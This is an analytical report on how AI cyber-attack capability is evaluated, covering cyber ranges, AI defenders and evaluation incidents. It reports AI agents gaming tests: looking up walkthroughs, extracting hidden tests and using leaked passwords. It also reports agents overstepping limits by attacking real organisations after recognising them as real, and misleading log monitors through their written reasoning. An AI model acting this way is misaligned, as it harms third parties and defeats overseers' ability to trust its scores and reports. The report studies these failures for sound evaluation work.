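The meaning of "hardened" also affects decisions about release. OpenAI uses the word in both conditions for the "critical" tier of its Preparedness Framework, so a looser reading makes it easier for a model to qualify. Zero Energy comes close to the second condition, which is carrying out an entire attack from a high-level goal, but the router fault let the agents skip the first stage, and the company was simulated. OpenAI had put both Astra models in the critical tier regardless, according to Diario TI.

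Irregular's evasion result is the most relevant to Zero Energy. Astra improved on Sol in every other area but was no better at evasion. Astra averaged 100% on the other two groups in Irregular's suite of short tasks, so the two tasks it never solved must both have been evasion tasks. The suite has only 22 tasks across all three groups, so the near-identical evasion averages could hide a modest gain or loss, and they do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, Zero Energy had no team to hide from, so it did not test evasion, and Astra's improvement over Sol there may not carry over to a monitored network.

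### A floor, and the NCSC's advice

AISI describes its result as a lower bound on the models' abilities. Engadget quotes it as saying that the behaviour it saw suggests "their capabilities likely exceed what we have shared". A better harness, a larger token budget or human guidance could improve the results. Agents that already succeed in every run on Zero Energy can improve there only in speed and cost, so testing for any hidden ability would require a harder network.

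The claim holds only for the network that AISI ran, which was easier than planned because of the router fault and the missing protections. The success rate could fall once AISI corrects these problems, even if the models are capable of more than they have shown so far.

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the results, Haigh warns against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. He bases that judgement partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds in companies, which the range didn't test. The judgement is plausible if many real networks are easier targets than Zero Energy, but a particular company can't use it to determine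 whether its own network is one of them.

Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expects models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. He bases this on AISI's estimate that they trail the leading models by four to six months. Much of his practical advice concerns conditions that Zero Energy left out or relaxed. He wants companies to update exposed systems within hours, take old systems offline if nobody can monitor them, and rehearse their response to an intrusion. Diario TI also reports his view that such attacks would be detectable, though detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

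## Networks whose defenders respond

Zero Energy had no security team, so its results can't show whether detection would have stopped the Astra models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues studied this with an older model, running an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. If nothing else changes, any drop in the attacker's score should be due to the defenders. The score fell to zero on several networks, but this is weak evidence that the attacker failed to adapt.

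### Three ways to place a defender

Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The researchers tried two models as defenders, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics designed to run on a customer's own hardware. They began with two simulated company networks from MHBench, an open-source range, one with 6 machines and the other with 30. Each machine held a flag, and each session lasted 60 minutes.

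In one arrangement, a single defender guarded one machine, chosen as a likely bottleneck for the attacker. In another, each machine had its own defender, and the defenders did not coordinate. In the last, one central defender controlled all the machines.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 | 18 to 21 |
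| A defender on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One defender controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

The two defending models did almost equally well. The paper's introduction claims that the attacker's capture rate fell from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the attacker had captured only 20 of the 30 flags on the larger network when it had no defender, so the rate there fell from 67%.

Guarding one machine achieved little because the networks contained near-copies of it. On the smaller network, the attacker went through a second web server with the same flaw. This isn't clear evidence of adaptation, because an agent that tries a known flaw on every server it finds would do the same. On the larger network, the researchers tried guarding three different machines. With Claude guarding an employee's computer, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than with no defender. The paper gives one result per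 combination, so differences of a flag or two may be chance. The researchers acknowledge that defences vary from run to run and need repeated testing.

A simpler explanation for the zeros than skilful defence is that, on the larger network, the defenders set all the machines to reject incoming connections by default, which made every server unreachable. In a real company, this would keep intruders out but also stop staff and customers from using the servers. The defenders had been instructed to keep services running, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

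The defenders also finished their initial hardening early, in at most 15 minutes, whereas the attacker needed 22 to 29 minutes to capture its first flag even with no defender present. After the hardening, the attacker faced a nearly fixed defence, and the defenders had little left to respond to.

When a route stayed open, the 60-minute limit affected the score. In one run on the smaller network, with Claude guarding a single machine, the attacker captured its first flag after 53 minutes and had four by the end. It would have scored zero under a 50-minute limit.

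### Two professional exercises

CYBER RANGES, a company that supplies ranges to military, government and business customers, provided two more realistic networks. One belongs to a fictional technology company, and the other joins a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own accounts and firewalls. The defender received a map, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. Sessions had no fixed length.

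| Network | Defender | Time | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 5h 04m | 6 |
| Technology company | None | 4h 11m | 11 |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12h 09m | 6 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4h 45m | 11 |
| Two organisations | None | About 48h over several sessions | 16 |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6h 53m | 0 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4h 39m | 0 |

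In the paper's headline results, Claude's defence cut the number of compromised machines by 45% on the first network and from 16 to 0 on the second. The 45% comes from comparing the defended run with whichever of two undefended runs had more compromised machines. In the other undefended run, the attacker took only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The defender's apparent effect on the first network is therefore no larger than the difference between the two undefended runs.

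On the second network, the comparison is between about 48 hours of attack without a defender and less than seven hours with one. The attacker took three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes. A drop from three machines to zero still favours the defender, but it is much less impressive than a drop from 16 to zero.

The technology company provides the best example of an attacker learning from a defender's response. Claude, as defender, changed every password in the company's main account system and blocked the attacker's address, but left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker got into those tools, found a log of the defender's commands and read a new administrator password there. That password hadn't existed when the run began, so the attacker can't have known it from training. The attacker's overall plan may have changed less than this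 suggests, since it had also gone through the monitoring tools when there was no defender.

The paper reports that Claude's defence tripled the time to compromise, from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. However, these figures are the lengths of the whole sessions. In the longer session, the attacker had taken over the account system after about four and a half hours, so much of the extra time came after the defender had lost control of the company's accounts.

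The smaller defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Claude. (The paper calls this ten times faster, but its figures give about six.) The early warning did not help. The defender changed no passwords, and the attacker controlled the account system after 1 hour 44 minutes. The defender later locked itself out of its machine. It lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as the attacker had taken in its better run against an undefended network.

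On the two-organisation network, Claude detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it within another 16. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block, for example by disguising its address and writing its own tools, but failed. In the other run, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine by mistake, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack, though the attacker still took nothing.

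Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that second zero to strong passwords and other protections already in the network. But the same protections were there when the attacker faced no defender, and it took machines in every session. Whatever the reason, a defender that did almost nothing useful got the same score as Claude, which found and blocked the attacker, so we can't be confident that Claude's zero was due to its response.

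The attacker also set off thousands of alerts, even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy. They acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders' detection look better than it is.

The paper's declaration of no competing interests is hard to accept because its authors include staff of Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the harness used by both sides, and of CYBER RANGES, which sells ranges. Both companies would benefit if customers concluded that static ranges are obsolete and small private models are competent defenders. However, the paper describes its defender's blunders in detail, which is more useful than its headline percentages.

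### What a score of zero means

When an attacker scores zero, it may have missed a route that was still open, or the defender may have closed every route. Only the first is a failure to adapt. If every route is closed, an agent that spends six hours testing sensible alternatives gets the same score as one that repeats its first scan for six hours.

To tell these apart, evaluators need proof that a route to the goal remained. Honarvar and Coppock did this for their rewritten puzzles by running the known solution on every version. This is harder when a defender responds, because it may close the last route during the attack. Evaluators could save copies of the network after the initial hardening and at intervals during the attack, then have a human expert or a scripted solution try to reach the goal from each copy. The defender should be running in these trials too, because it might block a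 route that works in its absence.

The expert must also start with only what the attacker could have found out by that point. Otherwise the trial might prove only that a route exists for someone who already knows a password the attacker could not have obtained. If the expert fails, the network might still have a solution, but evaluators should leave the run out of any claim about adaptation and report it as a result about the defence.

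Another control is to measure hardening separately from live response, because hardening a network before the attack creates a fixed defence, even if an AI does the work. Evaluators can do this by running four conditions, shown here with invented success rates for the attacker.

| | No defender during the attack | Live defender during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening beforehand | 80% | 60% |
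| Hardening beforehand | 30% | 25% |

In this example, the full defence lowers the attacker's success rate by 55 percentage points, and hardening alone accounts for 50 of them. Adding the live defender to the hardened network lowers the rate by only 5 more points, though it would lower it by 20 on an unhardened network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared the top-left condition with the bottom-right one, so we can't tell from their results how much the live response contributed.

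A live defender also makes the adaptation gain, the difference between an agent's scores with memory kept and memory wiped, harder to interpret. In a fixed network, a password from an earlier attempt stays useful. If the defender changes it, an agent that remembers the old one may waste time trying it and do worse than an agent that remembers nothing. The gain could then be negative even for an agent that learns well from feedback, so evaluators would have to check whether the agent notices that its notes are out of date. They would also need many runs per condition, because an AI defender's behaviour varies between runs.

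### Defenders that must keep services running

A defender can easily stop an attack if it is allowed to disconnect everything. To prevent this, evaluators can have programs act as ordinary users who log in, send mail and load web pages throughout the run. They can then count any outage against the defender. An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how much this can change the result.

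Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-and-defence contests on Hack The Box, a commercial hacking platform. In each, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own while attacking the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The platform deducted points when a team's services went down.

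| Outcome, out of 46 teams | Share |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opposing machine | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, kept services running and had no intrusion | 15.2% |

More than half of the teams patched something, but fewer than half of those kept their services fully available. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the weakness, such as the remote login configuration, and broke something in the process.

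The paper concludes that defenders have an advantage only if outages don't count, since the gap between the defenders' 54.3% success rate and the attackers' 28.3% is statistically significant and the gaps under the stricter definitions are not. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the sides are equal. For the definition that requires working services, the 95% interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers, so the data are consistent with a sizeable advantage for either side. The two sides' success rates also measure different achievements, so comparing them can't settle which side AI favours. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so defenders succeeded 72% of the time if every machine that escaped intrusion counts as a success, but only 15% of the time under another definition.

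Patching didn't visibly protect the machines either. According to the paper's record of each match, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders patched something (32%) and 5 of the other 21 (24%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. Some patches probably came after the intrusion or fixed the wrong weakness, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to attack and to patch. The number of patches therefore can't be used to measure protection.

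These contests also needed the solvability check. Balassone and colleagues say they couldn't always tell why an attack had failed. The attacker might have overlooked a weakness, attacked it incorrectly or done nothing, or the defence might have worked. Hack The Box doesn't publish a list of each machine's weaknesses, so the researchers couldn't check what was left to find. People also had to redirect some of the agents during the matches, so the results are weaker evidence of what agents can do on their own.

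### Five imitated attacker groups

Varying the attacker is another way to test whether a result holds up. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) returned to the two CYBER RANGES networks in June and had Claude Opus 4.6 attack them while imitating five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. Its instructions were based on public profiles of each group. Each imitation faced both defenders on both networks, making 20 runs of about six hours each. The defenders again had a 30-minute head start.

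According to the paper, all 10 runs on the technology company's network ended in compromise, and all 10 on the two-organisation network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. However, the paper classifies outcomes inconsistently. It requires control of the central accounts or at least three machines for a compromise, but it counts one run on the technology company's network as a compromise even though the attacker took only two machines and got no further than the firewalls. An attacker on the other network also took two machines, but the paper counts that run as a defence because this happened after the defender's session had ended. Applying one rule to both networks would weaken the pattern slightly but not remove it.

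The researchers conclude that network layout decided the outcome, but the two networks also differ in their passwords. The two-organisation network is divided into segments and has stronger passwords. The technology company's network is flat, so an intruder can move around it easily, and its security tools use factory passwords. Twenty runs on these two networks can't separate the effect of layout from that of passwords. The researchers could test the effect of layout by dividing the technology company's network into segments and leaving its passwords unchanged.

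The win-or-loss count also doesn't show how much the defender mattered. On the technology company's network, attackers took an average of 4.6 machines from Claude and 9.8 from alias2-mini. The paper attributes most of this gap to passwords, which Claude was more likely to change before the attack. Detection speed did not reliably predict the result. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in the run with the heaviest loss, 12 machines. These findings suggest that hardening did more than live response, but the study did not test hardening alone.

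The five imitations varied less than their names suggest. Every attacker began with the same kinds of scanning and password guessing. In 8 of the 10 runs on the technology company's network, attackers took over the defender's tool for managing machines. None of their instructions mentioned this, so they were responding to what they found, which was the same tool each time. No attacker used the usual methods for hiding an attack, even when imitating groups known for them. Changing the instructions left most of the behaviour unchanged, so evaluators would probably need different models or harnesses to vary the attacker properly.

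The failures on the two-organisation network are harder to interpret. *Synthetic APTs* argues that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating their scans. But the same model had taken over this network when given about 48 hours and no defender, so at least some routes must have existed before the hardening. If any of those routes survived it, the attackers that kept repeating their scans were failing to adapt. One attacker got through after its defender had stopped, which hints that a route may have survived at least once, but only a solvability check could confirm this.

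### Do such ranges stay difficult?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders won't saturate as puzzles did. Fixed puzzles get easier as models improve, but in these ranges the same improvements also strengthen the defender, so the attacker should always face a challenge.

This assumes that attack and defence improve together, which the paper's results give reason to doubt. As an attacker on MHBench, alias2-mini captured none of 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. But the two models were nearly equal as defenders on the two networks tested. Defence there may have been too easy for a better model to improve on, in which case future progress would help attackers more. Using the same model on both sides also doesn't guarantee an even contest, since one side beat the other on the technology company's network even though both were Claude. And because the defended runs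 used only one attacking model, they provide no evidence of how the balance shifts from one generation to the next.

A range also stops being useful if its defenders reduce every attacker's score to zero, because it can't distinguish a strong attacker from a weak one. Ties cause a similar problem, since a tie with few successful attacks could mean two good defenders or two poor attackers. When Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran 20-minute matches between models, 40% to 50% of machines ended in ties, with very little offensive success.

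Even if attack and defence do improve at the same rate, the score becomes relative to the defender. A simple model, similar to the one behind chess ratings, makes this clear. Let a be the attacker's ability and d the defender's. The attacker's chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

The attacker's chance of success depends only on the difference between a and d. If they are equal, the attacker succeeds half the time. If both then rise by 2, the attacker still succeeds half the time, so a chart of yearly scores would be flat. But the new attacker would beat the old defender 88% of the time, so a company that still has last year's defences would be in much more danger than before, and the chart would not show it.

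Evaluators can recover this information by keeping a few defenders unchanged, including their models, harnesses and instructions, and testing every new attacker against all of them. Models with published weights suit this best, because a company can withdraw or alter a model that it runs on its own servers. Attackers will eventually beat the old defenders every time, so evaluators would have to add stronger ones while the old ones still give useful scores. The range would therefore need updating, which responsive defenders were supposed to avoid, but evaluators could compare results from different years.

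### A live network with the response switched off

The most realistic environment in this line of research is a working university network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents search about 8,000 machines for security weaknesses. The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a harness in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to others and a separate component checks their findings. ARTEMIS keeps notes and summarises its progress, so it can work for many hours.

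Weaknesses earned more points if they were more severe or took more skill to find and exploit. The better of two ARTEMIS versions combined several models and came second overall with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were valid. The other version used GPT-5 throughout and scored 53.2. The same model scored 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex harness and 19.4 in CyAgent, a research harness, but both harnesses stopped early. ARTEMIS and CyAgent had scored about the same with GPT-5 on the Cybench puzzles (48.6% and 45.9%), so their puzzle scores would not have predicted the gap between them on the live network.

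ARTEMIS's persistence matters for adaptation, because an agent that quits after 20 minutes has little chance to learn from failure. But with 8,000 machines to search, an agent can also make progress by trying many of them. If it is blocked on one machine, it can move on to the next without working out what stopped it, whereas an attacker with a single target would have to understand the obstacle.

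The university's defences included firewalls on individual machines, regular patching and, on its more sensitive systems, intrusion detection. However, Lin and colleagues report that the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. This was sensible on a network that people depended on, but it means that the agents' rank among the professionals reflects how well they find weaknesses when detection has no consequences. The professionals had the same advantage, but it may have helped participants whose activity was easier to detect more than it helped the others.

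If the staff recorded the time of each of those approvals, the researchers could rescore every participant on what it had found before its first action that would normally have been blocked. This would be unfair to any agent that would have changed its methods after a block. Researchers could test whether agents do this in a later trial by having staff enforce their usual blocks in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. This would add little risk because staff normally enforce those blocks anyway.

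## What run records show about how agents succeeded

To rescore an agent on the university network by its first detectable action, evaluators would need its run record. This is the full log of the agent's actions, their results and the reasoning it wrote. Evaluators also need run records for simulated networks, because an agent can reach the goal in ways the designers did not mean to reward. It may find the answer online, read a file that belongs to the testing software, or attack a machine outside the exercise. Any of these can raise its score without showing that it learned to get past a defence.

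### How evaluators read the logs

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had more logs than people could read, so it used language models to search them for cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes a similar monitor that reads each run and flags any action that breaks the task's rules or falls outside its scope.

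All five models that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of their cyber runs. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8%. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes to mean that it depends heavily on how a developer trains its model.

These rates include failed attempts, so they don't show how many scores were too high. AISI says people also review the logs behind its published capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in them. That is reassuring about familiar kinds of cheating, but both the monitor and the reviewers could have missed a method they didn't recognise. AISI estimated how much the monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already found. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a tool for searching logs, supports the same kind of check.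 Evaluators could learn more by having a separate team plant new kinds of cheating in old logs and counting how many the monitor catches.

Logs can also reveal faults in the test. AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and the model persistently tried to cheat. A score of zero on that task doesn't measure the model's ability.

### Looked-up solutions and leaked instructions

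Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found all three of these problems in their own logs. Before adding defenders, they tested attackers on Dante, a practice network on Hack The Box with 15 machines and 27 flags. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 flags in about eight hours. The researchers then read the log and found that the agents had retrieved published walkthroughs. They could verify only 14 of the flags as legitimate, which lowered the score from 70% to 52%. The correction also removed the team's apparent advantage over a single agent running the same model, which had captured 14 flags.

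The corrected score may still be too high or too low. If the agents read the walkthroughs early, the descriptions of the network may have helped them with some of the 14. They might also have captured some of the other five unaided. A rerun without access to the walkthroughs would answer both questions. The researchers instead told later agents not to cheat, which they say reduced the problem, but blocking the pages would be more reliable. Researchers can find a search in the log, but they may find no trace of a walkthrough that an agent remembers from training.

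The other two problems arose on the simulated networks. When the attacker couldn't reach its intended targets, it turned to the platform hosting the range, the management network and the defender's machine. In another run, the attacker and defender shared a computer. The attacker found administrator passwords in the defender's instructions and used them to bypass all of the defender's hardening. The researchers put the extra targets off limits and moved the two agents to separate machines. They don't report how either problem affected the scores, but the published results from the two professional exercises should be free of the password leak, because the agents there had separate machines.

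Reading those instructions took much the same skill as finding the new administrator password in the technology company's monitoring tools. But the shared computer was a flaw in the test equipment, not in the simulated company, so the leak doesn't show that the agent could have got past the hardening.

### One model with three time horizons

Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to count it. This choice greatly affected the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate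 submissions to reveal hidden tests.

| How METR counts a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. If the model succeeds on most of the suite's longest tasks, the evaluator has to extrapolate beyond them, and the estimate can rise to almost any length.

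METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is the most cautious, but it can underrate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. Discarding the runs biases the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise do, because the remaining tasks are then the ones it finds easier. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can exploit the test. It would be better to fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and rerun the task, though the model may find another.

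METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. The Decoder points out that the counting rule determines whether Sol ranks below Claude Mythos Preview, which has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or far above it. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, so the comparison would be unreliable even without cheating.

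METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate from one evaluator's tests, and any correction based on it, may therefore not apply to another evaluator's tests.

### Agents that misjudged what was part of the test

An agent may also break out of a test because it misjudges where the test ends. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.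 The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target. Each time, it eventually wrote that the system was real but carried on. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan to publish harmful code would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model noticed that a machine it had taken over belonged to an account unrelated to the task, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

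In July, Anthropic thought this pattern might mean that more advanced models behave better, though it warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its follow-up assessment in September makes that explanation less likely. When the researchers restarted the research model's run, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its main error may therefore have been misjudging whether it had permission, since it already recognised that the company was real.

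The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting logs for METR, in a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first search missed the January incident because it didn't select those runs for review, so a better reviewer would not have caught it.

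AISI also had an incident that July, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

Scores would have been a poor guide to these events. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another attempt, so the run presumably counted as a failure. But over nearly 1,900 actions, it had worked around one obstacle after another, and its code had run on 15 real systems. A score of zero would not have reflected its persistence or the harm it did. If it had captured the flag this way, the run would have counted as a success even though Mythos 5 had ignored the task's boundaries.

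### What changes without the internet

AISI had deliberately given the agents in its incident internet access because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have had it too. Internet access used to be the default, but AISI now requires evaluators to justify it. Zero Energy ran without internet access.

Agents without internet access can't look up solutions, but removing access also somewhat changes the ability being tested. If a tool is missing or broken, they have to build or repair it themselves instead of downloading another. AISI's evidence from Zero Energy shows that the models can build or repair tools, but not that they would choose to if they could download a working one.

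Removing internet access probably understates what an attacker could do with the same model, since the attacker would be online. It also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. AISI could measure the difference by running one model on an older range with and without access. As a compromise, it could give agents a local copy of ordinary tools and manuals but no published solutions. AISI says it is building finer network controls to restrict what agents can reach while keeping its ranges realistic.

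### Whether an agent thinks it is in a test

Agents often have good reason to suspect they are being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. In an experiment that AISI described in April, an agent inside a sealed-off test system worked out AISI's name.

Such a suspicion could raise an agent's score. An agent that expects a solution to exist has a reason to keep looking, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and this could have helped even in Zero Energy. The agent may also take more risks if it thinks they won't hurt anyone. But it could score lower if it spends its effort looking for the program that grades it, or if it stops because it believes the target is real.

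Anthropic tested how much a model's stated belief affects what it does. The researchers restarted Mythos 5's run just before it committed to its plan and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more real or more simulated. When the edits suggested the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with its plan stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original plan in every run only when the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it still looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan.

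This suggests that changing what a model writes about its situation may not change its behaviour. The researchers measured whether the model took a harmful step, not whether it went on to find the flag, so the result doesn't show how belief affects scores. To measure that effect, evaluators could describe the same network as an exercise in some runs and as an authorised audit of a real company in others. The permitted actions would have to stay the same. A further version could warn the agent that there may be no solution.

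Tests of whether a model would behave safely on a real system are harder to design. In a simulated version of Mythos 5's task, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about using this result to predict how they would behave on a real network.

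### Written reasoning as evidence of hypothesis testing

The kind of hypothesis testing that AISI reported in Zero Energy is easiest to find in agents' written reasoning, but there are several reasons not to rely on that reasoning alone.

Run records may not include the agent's reasoning. In its study of cheating, AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the forbidden action. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely mentioned it, because it decides how much to reason before each step. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking a model afterwards is no substitute, since models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

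The reasoning can also misrepresent the evidence. Anthropic showed each result from Mythos 5's run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the system was real for only 1% of its actions. It described the results as simulated for 72% and ignored the question for the rest. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model in the run had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not. But the model also treated new evidence of a real system as proof that the simulation was elaborate.

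A run log can contain plenty of hypotheses and experiments even when the agent has misunderstood its environment. The internal research model, for example, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, then wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. For a long time, its experiments didn't correct this mistake.

In July, Anthropic said its models believed they were attacking simulated targets. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. It still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with the first two. This is broadly compatible with AISI's view that reasoning is insufficient on its own, since Anthropic also checked the reasoning against the models' behaviour.

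The same check would work for adaptation. When evaluators restart a run from a saved state, they could reverse the result of an agent's experiment instead of leaving it out. If the agent's next steps are the same either way, the experiment had no effect on its behaviour, however sensible the reasoning sounds. Anthropic's experiments show that such edits are practical but imperfect. A language model had to simulate later results, and the restarted model could still see its earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to continue.

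Those earlier actions seem to matter a great deal. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits directly before the model's next step, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and that step. This experiment tested an instruction rather than evidence about a network, but if evidence loses influence in the same way, an agent could draw the right conclusion from a failed attempt and still return to its old plan a few steps later. Evaluators should check whether a lesson still affects the agent's actions several steps after the agent writes it down.

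An agent's written reasoning can mislead automated reviewers too. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the logs of its incidents, they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Similarly, a monitor looking for adaptation could wrongly credit an agent with learning because its notes describe a careful experiment. To guard against this, evaluators could give one reviewer only the actions and results, give another the full log, and have a person examine the runs on which they disagree.

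## How budgets, software and small samples change the result

A run record shows how an agent succeeded once. Choices the evaluators made before the run, such as how many tokens to allow, partly determine whether the agent would succeed again or on another network.

### More tokens, higher scores

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the institute's two early ranges and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same amount, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens helps about as much as going from 5 to 10 million. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in relative terms. With a 59% gain, an agent that averaged 10 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones would average about 16.

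Some successes appear only at large budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the range The Last Ones with less than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that no model could complete it, although Claude Mythos Preview completed it with a larger budget.

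A low score at a small budget is weak evidence that an agent lacks the ability. The tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated one recent model's 80% time horizon at around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and around 4 hours with 50 million. A small cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

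Failure is stronger evidence of inability if a larger token budget no longer improves an agent's performance, but only for the harness in use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones within 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On SWE-Bench Pro, the software benchmark, raising the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score.

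Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls as a larger budget allows more successes, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is the most economical for an attacker, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at all should use a larger one.

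### What the extra tokens buy

Retrying alone can produce a logarithmic curve that may look like steady learning. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and on each attempt an agent with no memory has a 50% chance of solving an easy task, 5% for a medium one and 0.5% for a hard one. By the retry formula, it solves 29% of all tasks within 2 attempts, 58% within 20 and 88% within 200. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 30 percentage points without any learning. A range would give a similar curve if each obstacle took several times as many tries as the one before.

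McFadyen and colleagues tested how much feedback helps an agent that may submit many answers in one run. In one condition, they told the agent only that its answer had been saved, and in the other, they told it whether the answer was correct. In both conditions, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the agent couldn't tell which.

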